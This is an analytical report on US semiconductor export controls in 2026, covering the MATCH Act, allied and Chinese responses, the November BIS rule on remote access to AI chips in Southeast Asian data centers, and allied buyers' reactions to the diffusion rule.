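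The United States would claim authority over a foreign machine if it contained any controlled American part, or chips made with American technology or tools. Nearly every modern chipmaking machine meets that test. An ally that matched the American controls could have them lifted for its exporters, but the Commerce Department would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had become less strict.

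ChinaTalk expects the act to make tool controls almost impossible for a president to change. But the committee text expires after five years. If it became law at the end of December 2026, it would still outlast the current administration by almost three years.

American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill, says that the committee approved it by 36 votes to 8 and that senators put a stronger version into their defense bill. In June the bill's House sponsor proposed adding the 240-day terms to the House defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Tim Scott endorsed the act on December 3 as part of a group of bills that includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, but Congress had not released a final text by the next day, so allies did not know their deadline. If the president signed the bill on December 31, a 150-day deadline would fall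 in late May 2027, a 240-day deadline in late August, and a 240-day deadline with the extension in late October.

### The European response

The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June and grew more outspoken as the defense bill neared completion. Stanciuc reports that in November its foreign ministry told POLITICO that measures reaching beyond American borders were "unacceptable between partners." Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen repeated the objection in Beijing on November 25, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" a week later, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Chinese state media have an interest in playing up a quarrel between allies, but the ministry's statement to POLITICO is just as blunt.

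At a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays POLITICO's reporting. Germany has a direct stake because two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply ASML's optics and lasers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on controls rather than have them imposed. He also said Europe's existing controls had no leaks, which is true only if servicing doesn't count as a leak, and Congress disputes that.

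The Dutch object mainly to Washington deciding their export controls for them. They already restrict most of what Washington asks them to, and could in principle choose to restrict the servicing of chipmaking tools as well. Public pressure from Congress makes that harder, because any Dutch government that did so now would appear to be giving in.

ASML objects on commercial grounds. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. This looks like an upper limit, since the committee text exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. Beijing already strongly encourages its toolmakers, so the added effect may be small in lithography, where they lack technical skill more than demand. In etching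 and deposition, where Chinese tools are nearly good enough, losing Tokyo Electron as a competitor could help Chinese toolmakers considerably.

ChinaTalk compares the bill with President Reagan's attempt in 1982 to use sanctions to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered their companies to keep working, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the allies would be less likely to defy Washington this time, because the pipeline was meant to secure Europe's energy, while tool sales matter mostly to a few companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments have also already accepted American help in stopping banned tools from reaching China through other countries.

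Washington could in theory punish ASML by cutting it off from American technology, but this threat has a weakness that the pipeline sanctions did not. TSMC uses ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron use them to make memory. A serious interruption at ASML would slow new chip factories everywhere and deprive American data centers of the parts they were shortest of in 2026. Building AI clusters at home therefore limits how hard the United States can press ASML, the supplier it depends on most to deny rivals advanced chips.

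Tool controls could also help the buildout slightly. If ASML cannot make enough DUV machines to meet demand, a machine that the controls keep from SMIC can go to a memory factory in South Korea or Idaho. The gain would come late, since new factories take years to build.

### Whether stopping repairs would stop the factories

Advanced chipmaking tools need constant upkeep, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and do preventive maintenance. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think China's most advanced tools would be inoperable within a year without this help.

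It gives reasons to doubt the strong version of the claim. Most service engineers in China are Chinese, hired locally or through subcontractors, and Chinese factories could hire them at higher salaries. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine, for example, regularly needs a new excimer laser, usually from Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. The bill's wording is unclear on whether those companies could still deliver one if ASML could not service the machine. Beijing RSLaser might supply a Chinese replacement, and unauthorized copies of parts are common in the industry.

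The bill could do the most damage in lithography. ChinaTalk thinks that if ASML's machines in China did fail, advanced Chinese chipmaking could end for some years. A more likely outcome is a slow decline, in which older machines run less accurately, more wafers fail and managers strip some tools to repair others. Chinese output would fall, but there would be no clear date when the controls began to work, so the decline would be hard to tell from ordinary production trouble.

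### Korean factories in China

South Korea is involved in tool controls mostly as a customer. Samsung and SK Hynix use American tools to make a large share of their ordinary memory in China, at Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian. They used to have standing permission to bring those tools in, but BIS withdrew it from the end of 2025 and now licenses the two companies one year at a time.

Samsung and SK Hynix have stayed in China despite the yearly licenses. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that both are spending more through 2027 on Chinese plants that make NAND, the flash memory in storage drives, even as access to Western tools becomes less predictable. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026) attribute the upgrades to competition and demand from AI, and Samsung says it is working closely with Washington. The companies may also be installing machines now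 because they could lose their licenses next year.

Both companies have also been testing Chinese tools in case American rules tighten, according to the Thai business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026). Those tools cost 20 to 30 percent less than Western ones. These tests are better evidence for Dassen's argument than any of SMIC's purchases, because a toolmaker that satisfied Samsung would have proved itself to one of the world's most demanding customers.

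In one case, tool controls may directly obstruct investment in America. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, wants to install more American equipment at Dalian (Lee, 2026, *SK Hynix's China plans pose test for US semiconductor investment goals*). The group is also considering a $45 billion NAND investment in New York. *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) reports that Washington is withholding approval for the Dalian tools, which puts the New York plan under pressure as a year-end tax deadline approaches.

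It is hard to know how firmly the license and the investment are connected, because a company negotiating for a license gains by suggesting that a large American investment depends on it. The New York plant would make storage chips rather than HBM, so a delay would not reduce the supply of AI chips, though data centers also need a great deal of storage. Lee (2026) draws the broader conclusion in his title, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*. The case for that conclusion is strongest in memory, because if Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China fell behind for lack of tools, the world would have less memory during a shortage. The House text of the MATCH Act addresses this risk by exempting existing factories that non-Chinese companies own and run.

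### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei does not publish how many chips it ships. Estimates of its output still rest on little evidence, and those for 2025 differed by a factor of four. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all. A 910C contains two dies and has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, so 1.6 million dies would equal about 600,000 H100s, far fewer than the 14.3 million accelerators in the American forecast that CSIS cites.

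Chinese logic chips have improved. SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, had reportedly doubled by early 2025. In September 2026 Huawei announced that its Ascend 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. But a finished design is weak evidence of how many of these chips SMIC can produce.

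Memory looks like the tighter limit. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume two years after the United States restricted its sale to China. Huawei nonetheless sells chips with HBM under its own name and has not said who makes it. The memory could come from foreign stocks, which would run out, or from an undisclosed Chinese partner.

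CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, planned to begin producing HBM3E, the type the H200 uses, by the end of 2026. SK Hynix has made it in volume since March 2024. Popa (2026), citing Reuters in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, puts CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT would therefore need roughly 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips. It could otherwise use those wafers for ordinary memory, which is selling at high prices. Beijing may well accept the lost profit, since it cares more about getting AI chips.

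Prices are further evidence of this. Over about two months in the summer of 2026, Huawei raised its quoted price for the Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 percent, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000), and Cambricon raised the quoted price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). A worldwide memory shortage contributed to the increases along with the controls, but American chip designers can order from all three leading HBM makers, which Huawei cannot legally do.

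China's own EUV machine is probably years from production. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype earlier that year. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Once the machine works in a laboratory, it must still be made to run day and night in a factory with few errors, which took ASML many years. Until then, SMIC will rely on DUV machines and several passes per layer, so it will still need the tools and repairs that the MATCH Act covers.

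### Minerals as China's reply

China refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths. Gallium goes into power and radio chips, germanium into fiber-optic cable, and rare earths into the magnets of cooling fans and precision motors. By restricting them, Beijing could in principle make American data centers slower and more expensive to build. Several of its restrictions came soon after American or allied export controls:

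| Date | Chinese measure | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licenses for gallium and germanium exports | Japanese and Dutch tool controls |
| December 3, 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | The BIS rule of December 2 on HBM and tools |
| April 2025 | Licenses for seven rare earths and their magnets | New American tariffs |
| October 2025 | Wider rare earth controls, with separate review of uses in advanced chips | A BIS rule extending Entity List limits to subsidiaries |

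In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, China suspended its December 2024 ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, along with the rare earth controls of October 2025. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions, but only by two months. Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports the extension for rare earths. The suspension for gallium, germanium and antimony now runs to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force throughout, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes.

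The direct cost to the buildout appears to have been small. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion. That is less than half a percent of what the four largest data center companies expected to spend in 2026, and the loss would be spread across the whole economy. The largest American sites also kept growing quickly while the ban was in force, though this is weak evidence because buyers had stocks and could often get Chinese metal through third countries. A long cutoff of rare earth magnets could do more harm, because toolmakers and equipment suppliers have few other sources.

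Minerals have had a clearer effect on chip denial. In July 2025 Washington dropped its license requirement for chip design software after Beijing agreed to resume magnet exports. That November, as part of the truce, BIS suspended its new rule on subsidiaries for a year. Both times the United States relaxed a control to keep minerals coming, so retaliation weakened the denial half of the strategy before it could affect the data centers.

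Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) say that the latest suspension roughly matches the length of the trade truce. It also ends a few weeks after Congress was likely to finish the defense bill. ChinaTalk suggests that a law from Congress might provoke less retaliation than a decision by the president, who could tell Xi that he had no choice. It concedes that Beijing may not care which branch of government acted, and could restrict rare earths anyway.

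## The November 2026 rule and Southeast Asian data centers

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips or get enough of Huawei's could still rent Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In November BIS issued a rule meant to stop these rentals.

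### Why renting was legal

American export law mostly controls the movement of goods, software and technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover the sale of computing power over a network. BIS could forbid Nvidia to ship chips to ByteDance anywhere in the world, as its May 2026 guidance confirmed. But if a Malaysian company bought the chips and rented them to ByteDance, usually nobody needed a license.

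The Chinese business magazine *Caijing* (2026) explains the limits. A company on the Entity List could not rent controlled chips without permission, a customer could not hide behind a shell company, and nobody could send the chips on to China. People in the industry told the magazine that many Chinese AI companies had settled on training their models abroad and running them at home. Contracted data center capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from under 400 MW at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 GW.

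On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand to evade the controls. But renting the cluster was probably legal at the time unless Moonshot or the data center's owner had broken one of the limits that *Caijing* describes. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by early August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad.

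### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

Smuggling, which was always illegal, is even harder to measure than renting. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 AI chips into China the year before, but its range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nvidia's Singapore revenue is a poor measure of smuggling, though people often cite it. Customers billed there account for about 22 percent of the company's sales, but Nvidia says that large buyers handle their invoices in Singapore, that more than 99 percent of this equipment goes elsewhere, and that the invoices are no evidence of diversion to China.

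The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that buys from Nvidia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. Nvidia said it had investigated and found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips.

Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), relaying The Hill, says Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The New York Times reported that American authorities had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. That allegation does not show where Megaspeed's chips went.

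The US government blacklisted Megaspeed on November 24. Blacklisting requires much less proof than a conviction. To put a company on the Entity List, for example, officials need only reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against American security interests or may do so.

### How much compute China rents

Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, so every estimate is indirect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China has bought legally, smuggled in, made itself and rented abroad. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90 percent confidence that the figure is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. That would be about 14 percent of the world's total at the time, which was roughly 20 million. Domestic and rented chips make up most of China's total.

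*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a range for how much Chinese companies could be renting from American cloud companies, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound comes from taking the roughly 16 million that the cloud companies hold and subtracting what American laboratories rent. It is far above any likely value, since it is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese compute.

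Other estimates fall near the lower end. The Russian site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts rented compute at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites Institute for Progress estimates that China rents 23 percent of its compute abroad in 2026 and may rent 32 percent in 2027. If 1 million H100-equivalents is 23 percent of China's compute, the total is about 4.3 million, which is within ChinaTalk's range but well above its central estimate.

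Garcia Herrero also reports that two-thirds of this rental demand is in Southeast Asia, or about 670,000 H100-equivalents if the total is 1 million. SemiAnalysis reports that ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer, and that their largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, was expected to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or about 570,000 H100s by IFP's conversion. Either this cluster accounts for most of the region's Chinese rentals, or the estimate of 1 million is too low.

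### What BIS now requires

BIS filed the interim final rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.)

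Press accounts disagree about which data centers the rule covers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, places them in countries under an American arms embargo, while Inquisitr describes overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), supports Inquisitr. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to data centers "wherever located" if the exporter knows they will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country.

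A separate requirement does depend on location. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The two requirements combine like this:

| Owner and site | Customer | License needed for the chips? |
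|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | Malaysian hospital | No, but the exporter must report |
| American company in Malaysia | ByteDance, above the threshold | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian hospital | Yes |
| Finnish company in Finland | Finnish hospital | No |
| Finnish company in Finland | ByteDance, above the threshold | Yes |
| American company in Texas | ByteDance | No |

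The last row follows from the rule's scope. BIS has attached its condition to exports and later transfers abroad, so the condition doesn't apply to a chip that Nvidia delivers to Texas.

According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold for a significant amount is 12 million points of total processing performance. That equals about 760 H100s drawing roughly 1 MW, or about 200 GB300s, which fit in three racks. At the rate used earlier for the diffusion rule, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to train a model at the 10^26 threshold. BIS has therefore set the limit far below what frontier training requires, and Garcia Herrero says it covers almost any AI data center.

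An operator cannot easily avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among buildings, because BIS adds up the chips in data centers that are networked to work as one. A Chinese company that wanted 100,000 H100s without a license would have to spread them over more than 130 unconnected sites. Chips scattered that way would be useless for training a large model, though they could run small ones.

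Data center operators, exporters and foreign chip factories must check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The duty continues after the sale, so an operator that bought its chips for Malaysian customers needs a license if it later wants to rent more than the threshold to Alibaba. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Inquisitr mistakes this for the date the whole rule takes effect.

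An operator that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions," a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every few years, but less so to one that plans to sell its business. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal can be contested, and operators who relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions have an obvious reason to contest them.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on such a system. It is also hard to enforce, because the same GPU can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. Detecting the switch would require monitoring what customers run, which they do not usually let data center operators do.

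BIS will review license applications for chip rentals by Chinese customers case by case, but it presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to own the same chips at a site in Malaysia. The government can therefore approve or block rentals without changing the rule.

BIS also made it harder for companies to get chips they designed manufactured. Manufacturers such as TSMC must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless evidence shows otherwise. Designers in places where AI chips require a license now have fewer ways to provide that evidence. This will make it harder for a Chinese company to order AI chips from Taiwan through an affiliate in Malaysia, and also for a Malaysian designer with no connection to China to order them.

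### What came back from the diffusion rule

The new rule formally replaced the AI Diffusion Rule and revived part of its approach. Companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need permission to buy American AI chips, as they would have in the middle group of the 2025 Diffusion Rule. But the new rule does not return India, Switzerland and Israel to that group's restrictions, and it sets no national caps. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the State Department or the national security adviser.

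The November 2026 rule did not restore the 50 percent and 7 percent limits that kept a share of compute in the United States. An American operator can build as much in Malaysia as it likes, provided the exporter reports the shipments and the operator has a license for any large Chinese customer. BIS controls who owns and uses the chips, but no longer tries to influence how many are in the United States.

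American cloud companies still gain an advantage over local ones. If a bank in Kuala Lumpur needs computing power next month, Microsoft can install the chips without a license, while a Malaysian competitor would have to wait for one. The diffusion rule had also favored companies from close allies, but under the new exemption a Japanese company in Johor needs a license, just as a Malaysian one does.

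### How Southeast Asia and China responded

Malaysia's government told companies to comply, and Singapore defended its standing. Both had already acted against smuggling. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips, and in February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that went to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. These measures address chips that leave the country, but they don't stop a Chinese company from using chips in Johor remotely, which neither government had any reason to forbid.

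Their caution is understandable. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in American export controls. These penalties could hurt a country's whole economy, including industries that have nothing to do with data centers.

Investors reacted at once, and shares in one Malaysian company, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19 percent on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) warned that projects relying on Chinese demand were the most exposed, in an industry that already faced doubts about financing and returns.

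Garcia Herrero estimates from known owners and tenants that 32 percent of the working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is above 45 percent. These figures are uncertain because some tenants are unidentified. If all of them were Chinese, the share across the four countries would be 63 percent. Bridge and DayOne, whose ties to China run mainly through ByteDance, hold 35 percent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. Their main tenants now need licenses, and the two operators cannot use the exemption for American companies.

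Bank loans pay for much of the region's construction, so lenders can stall a project before BIS refuses anything. Banks in Southeast Asia made 31 percent of the $48 billion in syndicated data center loans since 2023, and Chinese banks 12 percent. Lenders now have to judge whether another tenant would take a building designed for ByteDance.

Nvidia had itself begun to restrict rentals to Chinese customers. On November 9, Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reported that the company was requiring its cloud partners to do 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese customers. If that quota applied to a single 100 MW site, Chinese customers could still have used 49 MW, whereas the new rule allowed them about 1 MW without a license. On December 1, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that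 Nvidia had told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments.

Chinese companies were contacting overseas data centers to reserve capacity before the rules changed, three unnamed people told Reuters, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Reserving early probably helped them little, because BIS gave existing customers no permanent right to continue.

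EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on November 17. China could, for example, resume several mineral controls it has paused. Garcia Herrero says the trade truce ends on January 10, more than five weeks before existing operators must have their licenses, so American negotiators could offer licenses for ByteDance's landlords in return for minerals. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, and predicts something in between.

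### The Remote Access Security Act and location checks

Congress has been working on a broader law. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and sent it to the Senate. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through a cloud service. BIS could impose conditions without a shipment or transfer, and it could control what Chinese companies rent in Texas as well as in Johor. The act would not require BIS to use this power. The negotiated version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would also cover Chinese companies' remote use of chips, but only abroad.

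Other bills would require location verification for AI chips. The best known is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2025. In the simplest design, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Hong Kong, some 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A chip in Johor could reply in one or two. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has copied its secret key.

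Such a check would have been useful in the Megaspeed dispute, where an inspector has to visit the buildings and count the chips. It would not detect remote access, because a chip in Johor that spends the year training a model for Alibaba would pass the check every time. Checking customers' ownership, in turn, does little to stop a buyer who lies about its customers and then ships the chips to Shenzhen. BIS needs both tools, but in November it added only stricter licensing and customer checks.

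### Where the lost demand goes

If Chinese companies lose their rented chips, they will want to replace them with domestic ones. Garcia Herrero reports that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55 to 75 percent below an H100, so replacing 1 million H100-equivalents would take 2.2 to 4 million of these chips. Huawei planned to produce only about 600,000 H100-equivalents in all of 2026. Chinese factories can't fill that gap in a year or two, although the demand will encourage them to expand.

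Beijing has a faster remedy. If 600,000 H200s really are waiting in Hong Kong, letting them into the mainland would make up for more than half of the lost rentals, and American companies would not get those chips anyway. Chinese officials have kept them out to protect Huawei, but they may reconsider because the rule increases China's need for the chips.

Moving to other countries should not help Chinese companies much, because the license requirement depends on who the customer is. Garcia Herrero notes that BIS could apply it to ByteDance's data centers in Finland, and that deals in Japan are already under review. Enforcement is less certain, because BIS depends on thousands of operators to identify their customers' owners correctly. A shell company in a country that BIS isn't watching closely could rent for months before anyone noticed.

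Asian data centers are already offering some of the freed capacity to Americans. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of the compute broker Liquid Compute as saying that they are "trying to broker it into the US." The B300s stay in Asia, and American companies use them over the network. This adds to American compute without a new power line or gas turbine in the United States, so it helps even where power is a tighter limit than chips. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a company that earns money on such deals and from the first week after the rule took effect. Falling rents are consistent with the broker's account, since American companies were short of chips at the time.

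New chips are different because Nvidia can sell them to someone in Ohio instead of sending them to Johor, provided a site in Ohio has power. Either way, American companies gain proportionally much less than Chinese companies lose. Suppose again that American companies have 10 units of compute and Chinese companies have 1, of which 0.23 is rented. If the rentals end and the chips sit idle, the ratio rises from 10:1 to 13:1. If American companies take over all the chips, it rises to 13.3:1. Both results are upper limits because they assume that BIS grants no licenses and that China finds no replacements.

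Chinese demand could also move to the United States, since BIS has not restricted rentals there. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that some Chinese companies probably rent American chips in the United States already, but that most have preferred other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. As they lose access to data centers in Southeast Asia, more of them may accept that risk. Any power an American cluster used to serve Alibaba would be unavailable to the American companies that the buildout was meant to supply.

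## How allied buyers in Europe and Asia have responded

Buyers in Europe, India, South Korea and Japan have worried more about how many American chips they can get, for how long and on what terms, than about losing Chinese customers. The Biden administration ranked them in January 2025. The Trump administration then courted them, but in June 2026 it cut them off from two American AI models through an export license letter. Governments responded by accepting American conditions, bargaining for better ones, building national clusters with American chips, or looking elsewhere for chips and cloud services. Most tried several of these at once.

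### The protests of early 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule split the EU, putting 10 member states in the top group and 17 in the middle group. The European Commission objected the same day. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and asked Washington to let all of it buy chips without limits. Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule disrupted the single market, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). A German company, for example, could have installed unlimited chips in Dresden, but would have needed a permit or a share of Poland's cap to install them across the border. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) added that the rule treated NATO allies unequally.

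The European governments that protested were far below their limits. Notes from Poland (2025) reports that Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital minister, put Polish use at less than 10 percent of the cap of 50,000 H100s. Portugal's supercomputer, Deucalion, had about 130 GPUs. Switzerland could have built four more machines like its Alps supercomputer by the end of 2027. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia chips, each with about the processing power of an H100, and together they come to about 170 million points, compared with a cap of 790 million. The non-profit CH++ calculated that the cap came to about 16,500 chips of the latest generation. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* compares that figure with the number of chips in Alps, which makes the cap look tighter than it was because the chips in Alps are older and less powerful.

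They were more worried about later years. Standerski said the cap would not hold Poland back in 2025 or 2026 but would be a problem in the long run. The Swiss supercomputing center was considering an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, years for which BIS had published no quotas. The limits also hurt Portugal's reputation. Rui Oliveira, who directs a Portuguese computing center, told ECO News that a map showing Portugal restricted and its neighbors free would make people ask what was wrong with the country (*US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal's chip purchases*). In May 2025, before BIS had enforced any of the limits, the European Commission acknowledged that they could count against a Portuguese bid for one of the EU's planned AI data centers, according to ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory* (2025).

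Large private projects stood to lose more than governments. Mathew (2025) reported in *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India* that the cap would not affect the Indian government's AI program, which initially planned to use 10,000 GPUs. But the Indian conglomerate Reliance was planning a 1-gigawatt data center with Nvidia at Jamnagar, according to Outlook Business, and a consortium was building a 1.2-gigawatt one at Sines in Portugal. At 1.31 kW per H100, a country's entire cap would have used about 65 megawatts, or 5 to 7 percent of either site's capacity. To fill the rest, the owners would have needed permits or tenants who had them.

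### Bargaining for a better rank

Switzerland hired the Washington law firm Akin Gump to lobby for full access to chips. Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* reports that the contract also covered lobbying against the 31 percent tariff President Trump had announced on Swiss goods. Poland asked for the reasons behind its ranking and expected talks to continue until mid-May, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025). Portugal sent Washington its own counterarguments. It had effectively banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2023, and American companies wanted to build data centers there. But the Chinese state held large stakes in Portugal's main power company, its grid operator and one of its biggest banks.

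In February 2025 Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched TRUST, a technology partnership that promised to speed up construction of American AI infrastructure in India. But the diffusion rule, which ranked countries for chip access and was due to take effect in May, would have limited that construction. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) describes an April meeting of officials, companies and experts from both countries. An executive from an American chip company expected India to exceed the rule's cap soon, and worried that its 7 percent limit would interfere with American cloud companies' plans there.

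Participants accepted the rule's purpose of preventing smuggling and keeping model training out of adversaries' hands, but they wanted each country's cap to depend on its population, its use of AI and how friendly it was to the United States. The request was reasonable, because BIS had given India, with 1.4 billion people, the same basic cap as Malta, with about half a million. A cap based only on population would also have been hard to defend, since a small country can host large data centers for customers elsewhere.

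The May 2025 rescission lifted the caps for every country, including those that had not lobbied, so it is impossible to tell whether any of this bargaining worked. Europe might have had more leverage than it used. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a cohesive European chip policy reduces Europe's bargaining power, even though ASML gives it control of a machine that every advanced chip factory needs.

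### Promises to buy and declarations to sign

In August 2025 the EU accepted American conditions as part of a wider trade deal. According to the joint statement published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, the EU intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centers and plans to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The South China Morning Post took this as a sign that Washington still expected to control where the chips ended up, even though it had dropped its limits on which member states could buy them.

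The pledge is weaker than it sounds. The German Marshall Fund (2025) points out that the framework is not legally binding, and the sentence on chips has no deadline, unlike the one on energy purchases. It is also unclear whether chips that American companies install in Europe, such as Microsoft's in Ireland, would count. If they do, American cloud companies could meet much of the target with purchases they would have made anyway.

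In their 2025 trade deals, Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea agreed to invest $350 billion. If some of that money goes into power plants and chip factories, it will help the domestic buildout more directly than European chip orders.

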